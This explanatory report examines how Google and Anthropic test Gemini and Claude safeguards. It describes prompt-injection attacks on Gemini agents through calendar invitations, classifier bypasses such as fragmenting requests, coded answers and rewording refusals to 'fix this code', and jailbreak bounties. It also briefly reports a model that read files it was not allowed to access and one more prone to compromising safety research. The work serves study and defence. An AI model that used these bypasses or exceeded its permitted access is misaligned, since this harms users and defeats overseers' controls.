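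The researchers say that the retraining did not noticeably harm Gemini's general abilities. Their main evidence is a high score on a public leaderboard, which doesn't show how the same model would have scored without the retraining. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) called Gemini 2.5 its "most secure model family to date". This may well have been true, because earlier Gemini models were very easy to attack.

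### The current programme for Workspace

Google now runs a broader programme for Workspace, its office suite that includes Gmail and Docs. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists four sources of new attacks. Specialist teams imitate realistic attackers, automated systems generate and improve attacks, outside researchers report flaws for rewards, and staff look for attacks published by others. Google also invites some researchers to live hacking events to attack unreleased features.

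Every new attack goes into a catalogue. Staff reproduce it, check whether they already have it, classify its technique and effect, and assign someone to deal with it. A system called Simula then generates variants. Google uses some of these to retrain its defences and holds others back for testing.

The quickest defences to change are fixed rules, such as requiring the user to confirm an action or blocking certain links. Retraining a classifier or Gemini itself takes longer. To test whether a change helps, Google simulates attacks on several Workspace products with the defence on and then off.

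This process is sensible, and it tests the finished product as well as the model. But Gavish says only that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, and gives no success rates. The only percentage in the post is a 75% increase in the generation of synthetic data, which measures the activity of the process rather than the safety of the product. Figures on recent defences are available elsewhere, for instance in the small experiment by Kurakin and colleagues on Gemini 3.6 Flash.

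### What Google can do that outsiders can't

An outsider could copy some of Google's methods. TAP needs only the model's replies, and Shi and colleagues note that an attacker can sometimes estimate the probabilities that the other methods use. Google's larger advantage is that it can attack every version of Gemini, including unreleased ones, and repeat the same tests for years. It can also run thousands of attacks without losing access to the model.

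Google can also find out why an attack failed by switching off each defence in turn. An outsider who sends a malicious calendar invitation to their own account and sees nothing happen cannot tell whether the model ignored the instruction, a classifier removed it, or a rule blocked the action. This matters because an attack that only one defence stops could succeed if that defence later fails. When Google finds a weakness in the model itself, it can retrain the model, whereas an outsider can only report the problem.

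Shi and colleagues left some of the attacks they tested out of their published results for brevity, including some that make an agent carry out financial transactions. They say the published scenarios are representative of the full set, but readers cannot check this. They also did not fully test the JSON scenarios on Gemini 2.5, because results from earlier models led them to expect similar resistance.

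It is also unclear when the attackers stopped searching. The published query counts include only the queries an attacker needed to find its best text, not any it made afterwards. A low success rate could mean that the model is hard to attack or that the search ended early.

The scope was also narrow, as the researchers acknowledge. Each attack had to trigger one extra action immediately after Gemini read the malicious text, and most of the tests used only text. The researchers also attacked the model without the additional safeguards in Google's products. Still, the decision to publish the 94.6% figure suggests that the company wanted more than good publicity.

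### Attacks through calendar invitations

In February 2025, three months before that paper came out, three researchers from outside Google told the company that they had attacked its finished products. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes their attacks on the Gemini web and mobile apps and Google Assistant. The researchers worked at Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach, and they attacked only their own accounts and devices.

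Most of their attacks began with a calendar invitation that had malicious instructions in its title. Gemini didn't read the title until the user asked about upcoming events. In the more serious attacks, Gemini answered normally and did what the attacker wanted only after the user's next message, such as a word of thanks.

This delay got around a safeguard in the assistant's design. A coordinating model plans each task and passes the parts to separate agents for the calendar, email, home devices and so on. Only the coordinator can start an agent, so a compromised calendar agent cannot directly open a window. But the calendar agent's report to the coordinator contained the malicious title, and on the next turn the coordinator started the home agent itself.

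Nassi and colleagues used this method to open a window, switch on a boiler and turn on the lights. On Android phones, they also got Gemini to open other apps. They started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, found the phone's approximate location, and sent the titles of meetings and the subject of an email to a website they controlled.

They rated 14 attacks with a method adapted from a car-security standard. The method combines a likelihood score with an impact score, which is the worst of the financial, practical, safety and privacy effects. The table also gives their ratings for a hypothetical assistant with a set of defences they recommend.

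| Attack | Original rating | Rating with recommended defences |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, spreading a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Producing abusive messages, switching on the boiler or lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Sending spam, deleting calendar events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
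| Spreading disinformation | Low | Very low |

The researchers say 73% of the threats are high to critical, but the table lists 10 out of 14, or 71%. They may have counted the Zoom attack twice, once for invitations and once for email, which would make it 11 out of 15.

The researchers did not carry out all 14 attacks themselves. The worm and the phishing attack are extensions of attacks they did carry out, and for disinformation they rely on an earlier demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger.

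The likelihood score is the average of six factors, each rated from 0 to 3. They cover the equipment, skill, knowledge and preparation time an attacker needs, how often an opportunity arises, and how much the victim has to do. Most of the attacks score 3, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 2, in that order, for an average of 2.5, just above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely". None of the factors measures how often attempts succeed. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which re-analyses the Zoom attack, notes that a question about the calendar doesn't always trigger it. The study shows that the attacks were possible and required few resources, but it gives no success rate to compare with Google's.

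The lower ratings are the weakest part of the study. They depend on the assumption that an attacker would need a cluster of specialised processors, expertise in AI, inside knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. These requirements give an average score of 1.17, just under the 1.2 limit for "unlikely". One more point on any factor would raise all six "medium" ratings to "high".

The assumption about effort also looks doubtful. One recommended defence, much like MELON, compares what the assistant does with and without the outside content, and Nasr and colleagues usually got past MELON. A rule that makes the user approve each risky action would be harder to get around, provided users read what they approve.

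### Google's response

On 22 February 2025, Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks through Google's reward programme for security flaws. Google asked for 90 days to fix the flaws and met the researchers on 6 March. Before the study came out in August, Google had added more requests for user confirmation, stricter handling of suspicious links and better classifiers for detecting injections.

Google calls the scenarios "theoretical" in its published reply, although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video. It also thanks them for work that "helped us spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack". Google says it repeated the original attacks and many variations, and that its defences held. This was again internal testing, and Google's statement is the only evidence readers have for the result.

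Google did not choose the outsiders or set the scope of their work, but it influenced when they published and asked them to include its reply. They had much less access than Shi and colleagues. They could not see the model's probabilities, test unreleased models or switch off a defence.

The two studies got different results mainly because they attacked different targets. Shi and colleagues measured how often one model took one forbidden step. Nassi and colleagues looked for a way to attack a whole product, and the one they found depended on a delay and on one agent passing text to another. Google's published internal tests could not have found this attack because they ended after a single step. Google may have tested longer attacks privately, and it says some of the fixes were already under way, but its description of the attack as novel suggests it had missed this one.

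Shi and colleagues point out that Google's products have safeguards beyond the model, but their internal paper leaves open how well these protect users. In the outside study, Nassi and colleagues list five such layers that Google had described publicly, including classifiers and user confirmation. They say that these were either ineffective or not yet in place during their study in early 2025, and so did not protect users from malicious invitations.

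### Other outside findings

Outsiders had warned Google about the same weakness before. In *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation*, published through the security company HiddenLayer, Martin and Yeung (2024) showed that malicious emails and documents could make Gemini give misleading answers to Workspace users. Shi and colleagues cite this work among the public attacks that Google's internal test scenario resembles.

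Fixes did not always satisfy the people who found the flaws. iTnews' *Google Gemini for Workspace vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports on an injection technique that Figueroa, a technical product manager, considered still usable. It was rated only moderate because the user had to take part, but an attacker could send it in bulk. Figueroa suggested that newsletters and automated ticketing emails could carry similar attacks, letting one compromised business account reach thousands of people.

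### What Google discloses about Gemini 4

Google's safety reports cover a different danger, a user who deliberately seeks Gemini's help to cause harm. On 30 September, AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company was withholding its latest major model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. Two weeks later, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could all use the model. Google DeepMind updated the model card the same day.

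Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on "independent external safety testing" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, and for harmful manipulation. Each section is about a page long, while Google's own assessment of the manipulation risk is about 11 pages. The report also has a chapter on how Google rates the severity of jailbreaks and how well the safeguards resist them in cybersecurity and in chemistry and biology.

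"Independent" is Google's own word, and Google may still have controlled the tests. Its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a set of rules for handling severe risks, provides for outside help "where required or appropriate", which leaves Google a lot of discretion.

Critics have complained about how little Google disclosed with earlier models. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that the company had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card, despite earlier promises of openness. A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report would follow. When the card appeared, Bankston, an expert, told Fortune that it lacked important results, such as details of red-teaming for bioweapon instructions. He thought Google might not have finished its tests or might be holding back the results until the model left preview.

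The blogger thezvi objected that Google had not named the outside organisations that tested Gemini 3. If they were named, they could at least confirm Google's basic account on the day of release and say whether they had found anything alarming, even if their full reports took longer.

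## How Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 before release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The underlying model was better at hacking than any the company had offered to the general public, so Anthropic relied on classifiers to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. It developed them from a method it published in January 2025. Since then, its main evidence that such classifiers work has been that outsiders attacked the system for many hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

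### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers trained using a "constitution", a written list of rules about which content is allowed or forbidden. Anthropic's blog post of the same title (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model with no refusal training writes questions and answers of both kinds. The researchers then translate and reword these, put them in the form of known jailbreaks, and train the classifiers on the results. One classifier checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

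Anthropic tested a prototype defence with a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for the flaws they report. It invited 405 of the 800 applicants, and about 183 of those invited actively took part. They tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a long-superseded model, to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants knew how the defence was built and could earn up to $15,000 for one jailbreak. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for harmful detail as an unprotected model's answer.

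None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six questions, but when Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five. The team's best estimate was that participants worked 4,720 hours, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417, so the published "over 3,000 hours" is a cautious figure from the low end. Even that figure relies partly on participants' own accounts of how long they worked.

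The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website. A system that refuses this much should be hard to jailbreak, but nobody could sell it. The most successful participants mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording questions until they were almost harmless or by getting very long answers that earned points through volume. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a software error had let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. The team attributed this to the surrounding software rather than the classifier, though someone trying to build a weapon could have exploited it either way.

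An improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight questions, all on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four $55,000 in total.

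Anthropic's classifiers held for the first five days of the challenge but not for the full week. Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, and because the company didn't repair the classifiers during the week. Both points are fair, but real attackers have more than a week.

### The design behind Fable 5

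*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around the original design. Attackers could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking fragments for the model to reassemble, or have the model answer in coded language that seemed harmless when read without the question. The team therefore built an "exchange classifier", which checks the question and the answer together.

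The final version works in two stages because running a large classifier on every conversation takes a lot of compute. A *probe*, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, screens all traffic with almost no extra compute. Only suspicious conversations go on to a larger classifier, and the final decision combines the results of both. The system flags 0.05% of ordinary traffic and uses about a fortieth as much compute as the first exchange classifier.

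The team paid people to attack each version, again with questions about weapons. The old design failed in 13 serious cases over 695,000 queries. Four of these were universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours to find. The exchange classifier failed twice in 226,000 queries, including one universal jailbreak that took 100 hours to find. The new failure rate is less than half the old one, but at the old rate there would have been only about four failures in 226,000 queries, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

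Bounty participants found five serious weaknesses in an intermediate two-stage version, but no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. More than 1,700 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak for the final version, which is encouraging, but bounty participants had already missed such jailbreaks in the earlier version.

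Getting past the classifiers often makes the model less useful. The team tried two jailbreaks against the older classifier design on Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. An attacker might still find a jailbreak that reduces accuracy less.

### Eight tests of the cyber safeguards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a similar two-stage system for cybersecurity. When the classifiers flag a request on Anthropic's website, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges, giving extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

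Anthropic first tested the safeguards against undisguised hacking. In ExploitBench, a model gets up to 300 turns to build a working attack from a known browser flaw. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic says Fable made no progress on four other hacking tests.

For the attacks, Anthropic wrote a set of realistic offensive tasks, such as exploiting a software flaw, writing ransomware or taking over a target system. It chose tasks that the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would probably be due to the safeguards rather than the model's lack of skill. Most testers worked from this set, but UK AISI was free to decide what to test. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but not to be perfect.

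| Tester | Target | Effort and access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5, final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days; manual and automated attacks | Answers to single hacking questions, then several steps of some agent tasks |
| Public bounty run with Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours; no API, no rewinding | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
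| Private bounty run with Gray Swan | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions; no API, no rewinding | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run, with rewinding | 5.4% of short tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack; about five on another technique | A Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
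| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on a ransomware task, with established techniques | No jailbreak |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Duration not given | No task completed; inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5, final safeguards | Single requests, with and without 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers |

The unnamed partner tried 30 published jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and none worked. UK AISI developed its own jailbreak against the same safeguards and got answers to single requests within hours. As in the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, the safeguards' success against published attacks was weak evidence that they would stop a capable attacker with a new one.

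After about two more days, UK AISI extended its jailbreak to agents. The model sometimes took several malicious steps in a row, but UK AISI could not reliably get it through a whole long task. The institute was still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model. It warned that the hours it spent should not be used to compare Fable's safeguards with those of other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks.

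In four of the eight tests, Opus 4.8 stood in for Fable 5, with Fable's classifier and a new probe. A probe reads one model's internal activity, so Anthropic had to train a separate one for Opus. It used the same data as for Fable's probe and believes the two systems are similar, but acknowledges they are not identical. For the public bounty, the stand-in let anyone attack the system without Anthropic opening up an unreleased model.

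In the launch announcement, Anthropic says it had seen no successful jailbreaks of its "production system" on more complex and realistic tasks. By then, Trajectory Labs had used a jailbroken model to exploit a flaw in Firefox, a nontrivial task from Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic's statement may be accurate, because the jailbroken model was the stand-in, Opus 4.8, but a reader of the announcement alone would not know that Fable's safeguards had failed on another model.

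### The automated attacker

Anthropic's own test used an agent built from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without refusal training. The agent received a short hacking task and tried to get the target model to do it. It broke the task into smaller pieces and sent them one at a time, over as many as 400 turns. If the safeguards blocked a request, the agent could go back to an earlier point in the conversation and continue as though the request had never happened, or start again from the beginning.

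This test was harder than the bounties in one way, because the agent could rewind a blocked conversation and keep everything that had worked so far, while a bounty participant had to start over. The agent also didn't tire. But it was an older and less capable model than its target, and it may have been less inventive than a skilled person.

Attacks succeeded on 5.4% of tasks with Fable 5 and 56.6% with Opus 4.8, according to SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public*. Anthropic puts the rate for Opus 4.7 at 73%. The company cautions that the tasks were mostly simple and not representative of real attacks. Some only involved encrypting files on a remote server.

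Because of this caveat, the 5.4% figure could be too high or too low. Each added step in a long, realistic attack gives the classifiers another chance to detect it, so the success rate on complete attacks should be lower. But real attacks also consist of simple steps. Encrypting files on someone else's server is a large part of what ransomware does, and an attacker could do the remaining steps with another model or by hand.

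The comparison with Opus 4.8 may also make Fable's safeguards look stronger than they are. Anthropic designed them to block security work that could be either defensive or offensive, and recommends Opus 4.8 for that work, with access through a verification scheme. Part of the gap may therefore come from Fable refusing a wider range of tasks, rather than from its safeguards being harder to fool. Security specialists complained about how much Fable refused. SC Media quotes IBM's Valentina Palmiotti as saying it would reject even a request to read a blog post, and reports that a request to "write secure code" also set off the safeguards.

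Another difficulty is that Anthropic had trained the classifiers partly on attacks from its internal automated red-teamers, and built this agent as part of its work to improve the classifiers. If the training data included the agent's earlier attacks, the safeguards had already been trained against the attacker used to test them, and the 5.4% would be a poor guide to how they would do against an unfamiliar one.

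### "Over 1,000 hours"

Anthropic's best-known claim about Fable's safeguards is that its external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. Nearly all of these hours came from the public bounty, in which testers attacked Opus 4.8. The figure is also an estimate, based on about 100,000 attempts that Anthropic believes correspond to "on the order of 1,000 hours". That averages one attempt every 36 seconds, which suggests that many were quick tries and relatively few were patient attacks on a long task.

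The bounty is good evidence that a simple jailbreak anyone could copy was not easy to find. If pasting in a paragraph from an internet forum could bypass the model's safeguards, some of these participants would probably have found out. Jailbreaks of this kind are also the most likely to cause widespread abuse.

The result is much weaker evidence that determined attackers would fail. Suppose that every hour of work had the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak. If finding one took 100 hours on average, the chance that the bounty's participants would find none in 1,000 hours would be less than 0.01%. If it took 500 hours on average, the chance would be e^(−1000/500), or about 14%. Five attackers working 40-hour weeks could put in 500 hours in two and a half weeks.

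The hours that different testers spend are also not directly comparable. UK AISI needed only a few hours to get hacking advice out of the real Fable, while the public bounty participants spent about 1,000 and broke two simple tasks. Skill probably explains some of this difference, but so does access. UK AISI used automated attacks, while the bounty participants had no API and so couldn't use highly automated methods like those that helped experts break the intermediate classifier described by Cunningham and colleagues.

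Much also depends on how Anthropic defines "universal". In the 2025 bounty, a universal jailbreak had to extract detailed answers to all ten questions. For Fable, Anthropic defines it as any prompt, script or harness that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. UK AISI's jailbreak did not meet this definition, although it yielded material about finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said the institute had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak, which is true but omits how quickly the institute got its first useful answers.

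Anthropic's stated aim is to make universal jailbreaks slow and expensive enough for its staff to detect them before anyone uses them at scale, because it considers preventing them altogether probably impossible. Etay Maor of Cato Networks similarly told SC Media that the safeguards were "speed bumps rather than barricades". The hours in the bounty measure only how long the first part of an attack takes. A better test of Anthropic's aim would also measure how soon it notices an attacker and how fast it can repair the gap.

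All eight tests concerned cybersecurity. Fable also has new classifiers that pass most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. The system card has no comparable section on attempts to break these classifiers.

### Prompt injection

Anthropic tested resistance to indirect prompt injection on Mythos 5, the version of the model without Fable's extra classifiers. Those classifiers can route a request to another model, which would have confounded the results.

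The first test was Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which grew out of the public contest of spring 2025. Gray Swan ran it on 19 scenarios, using attacks that had already worked on several models. A single attack on Mythos 5 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and with a hundred attacks, at least one succeeded 4.8% of the time. This was Anthropic's best result so far, but Claude models have scored close to the maximum on this benchmark for several releases, and Anthropic says it is looking for harder tests.

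For coding and computer use, Anthropic used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, with 200 attempts per scenario. For web browsing, it collected attacks by professional red-teamers in 129 simulated environments and allowed ten attempts in each. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios broken at least once. The row for ART gives the chance that at least one of a hundred attacks succeeds. All three models used extended thinking, in which they reason before answering.

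| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART, model alone | 4.8% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Coding, with safeguards | 0.41% (11 of 40) | 0% (0 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) |
| Computer use, with safeguards | 0.46% (3 of 14) | 0.32% (2 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) |
| Browsing, with the safeguards then in use | 6.5% (25 of 129) | 2.0% (8 of 129) | 0.5% (5 of 129) |
| Browsing, with updated safeguards | 0% (0 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |

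Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, an earlier model that only selected organisations could use. Mythos 5 resisted attacks best only on the benchmark that had become too easy. In coding and computer use, it did far better than Opus 4.8 but slightly worse than Mythos Preview. In browsing, it did much worse than both. Without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about as often as attacks on Opus 4.8 (29.7% against 31.5%). The existing safeguards stopped nearly all the attacks on Opus 4.8 but missed a good number of those on Mythos 5.

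Anthropic then built better browsing safeguards, which reduced the figure to zero. It deserves credit for finding and publishing the problem. But it developed the safeguards after seeing these results and tested them in the same 129 environments, so some new attacks might well succeed. When the card came out, Anthropic planned to add the safeguards to its products but had not yet done so.

The coding test was also less demanding than it looks. Anthropic presents it as a test against an adaptive attacker, but Shade had practised on earlier models and not on Mythos 5. Shi and colleagues found with Gemini 2.5 that attacks developed on an older model can make a new one look safer than it is. An attacker that had practised on Mythos 5 would probably have succeeded in more than 11 of the 40 scenarios.

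In the coding test, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios with the safeguards and 8 without them. Anthropic attributes the increase to chance. In the extra scenarios, one attempt out of 200 succeeded with the safeguards and none succeeded without them, and Anthropic's statistical test found no reliable difference.

### A single document

Nearly everything the public could learn about these tests at launch came from Anthropic. The company chose the outside firms, wrote the tasks that most of them used and summarised their findings. The card does not name one partner, so outsiders cannot ask it what it did. Gray Swan, which Anthropic calls a partner, hosted both bounties, ran the ART benchmark and supplied the attacker for the coding and computer-use tests. It therefore contributed to much of the outside evidence and some of the internal evidence.

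UK AISI's findings are an exception because Anthropic printed the institute's own statement, which includes how quickly the first jailbreak came and which conclusions the institute thought premature. In its summary at the front of the card, Anthropic describes breaking the safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Someone who read only UK AISI's statement might think it less difficult than that.

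According to the card, Trajectory Labs developed its Firefox attack on an earlier version of the safeguards and then spent five days adapting it to the launch configuration. SC Media mentioned only the earlier version, which makes the result sound less worrying than it is.

The most systematic outside review came from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers studied the documentation and did not test the models, which the US government had forced offline by the time the analysis appeared.

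Outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or private methods, others on very large amounts of computing or settings that customers cannot use. Red-teaming results are at least as hard to check, since repeating them would require Anthropic's tasks, its attacking agent and the exact safeguards in place at the time. Mythos 5 was not on public sale. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, which tested Fable before launch, saw it fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks.

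Simula also objects to how Anthropic presented bad news. UK AISI had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, and the model had become worse at resisting prompt injection and at handling conversations about self-harm. Simula's researchers say that Anthropic reported these declines quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and call this the clearest sign that it presented the model as better than the evidence shows.

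The criticism fits the browsing result better than the decline on suicide and self-harm, which Anthropic mentions in the summary at the front of the card. Anthropic leaves the browsing result out of that summary, where it says the model was broadly comparable to its predecessors on prompt injection and had set a record on Gray Swan's benchmark. Elsewhere in the card it calls Fable its "most robust generally-available model" against prompt injection, although Opus 4.8 was also generally available and did better on browsing with the safeguards then in use.

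The centre also criticised a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying users. This was probably the original version of Fable's restrictions on AI development. Anthropic changed the card on 11 June to describe a replacement, which passes such requests to an Opus model. Simula found similar problems in the cards from OpenAI and Google. It thought Anthropic disclosed more than either company about how its models compared with competitors' and about test questions leaking into training data.

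### Later versions

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic published its next card, the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In the summary, the company says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. This does not rule out jailbreaks that Anthropic considers less severe, and readers need to know how the company defines "critical severity" before they can compare this finding with the launch announcement's claim about universal jailbreaks of Fable 5.

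Fable 5.1's safeguards now let any user search source code for vulnerabilities, and its classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic now reports separately on whether the safeguards cover the right requests and whether they withstand attack, which should make it easier to tell a robust classifier from one that just blocks more requests. The part on robustness is divided into internal and "additional external" testing, and no longer has separate sections for UK AISI and the bug bounty.

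For prompt injection, Anthropic replaced ART in its summary with a newer external benchmark, on which Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model so far. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low" because its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. One outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to access, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity. As before, Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. It kept the division between Fable and Mythos in version 5.2.

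## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 after an outside report

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after its release because of US export controls. Researchers at Amazon had reported that the model would find and fix security flaws in software if they reworded a request it had refused. The argument that followed was mostly about whether this was a failure of the safeguards and, if so, how serious it was.

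### The first jailbreak claims

Outsiders began claiming to have jailbroken the model soon after its release on 9 June 2026. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have used several AI agents together to get useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny posted screenshots and what appeared to be the model's internal instructions.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, but had not got past the separate classifiers that guard against the worst dangers. Anthropic said that nearly all language models can be coaxed in this way. It also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable and that the rest contained only general, already public information. In its view, a true jailbreak would have to give meaningful help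 with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Screenshots don't reliably show which model wrote an answer, so readers could not use them to settle the dispute.

The security company 0din, which pays researchers for jailbreaks and sells a scanning tool, ran its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks against Fable on the first day. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 worked, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall calls 11 a minimum because the withdrawal cut the testing short.

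Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, so the success rate is unknown, and doesn't describe what the 11 jailbreaks extracted. They may have bypassed the model's refusals but not the classifiers, as Anthropic said of Pliny's. That could also explain why none of the 30 public jailbreaks worked in Anthropic's pre-release tests. The fall from 130 to 11 is more informative, provided 0din judged all three models by the same standard.

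### What Amazon's researchers did

The most detailed public description of Amazon's unpublished report comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. Anthropic sent her the report privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to "review the code for security issues". Fable refused, but it complied when they then asked the models to "fix this code". The researchers used several manual steps to turn Fable's output into scripts that tested the patches.

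A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could therefore use the same process to look for weaknesses in someone else's software. A test script may also help an attacker, because one way to test a patch is to try the attack it should prevent.

Anthropic's first statement mentioned only the discovery of a few minor, already known flaws. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris's post mentions the test scripts but not this demonstration.

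### From a phone call to export controls

Amazon told Anthropic about the problem first, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of every developer's leading models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

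Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take Fable and Mythos down within 90 minutes, and was given no details of the threat. Both accounts could be true if the early conversations were about the jailbreak and the deadline came as a surprise.

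At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone's access to both models.

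### The government's reasons

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg later published the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals. Commerce did not explain which such uses it meant. The essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain", partly because people who use Fable over the internet never receive the model itself.

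David Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology, gave a fuller explanation on X the next day, which Tom's Hardware summarises in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past the guardrails separating Fable from the full hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious, and denied any connection with Anthropic's earlier disputes with the administration, including one over military use of its models.

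A White House official said the administration had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). The agency was not a neutral reviewer, because it had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan.

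The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the withdrawal. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. If the suspicion influenced the decision, the withdrawal is weaker evidence that officials thought Amazon's finding was serious.

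### Amazon's independence

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing power and offers Claude to its own cloud customers. Amazon was among the first companies to get access to Mythos, which may be how its researchers could run the same requests on that model. An outsider with an ordinary account could have tested Fable but not Mythos.

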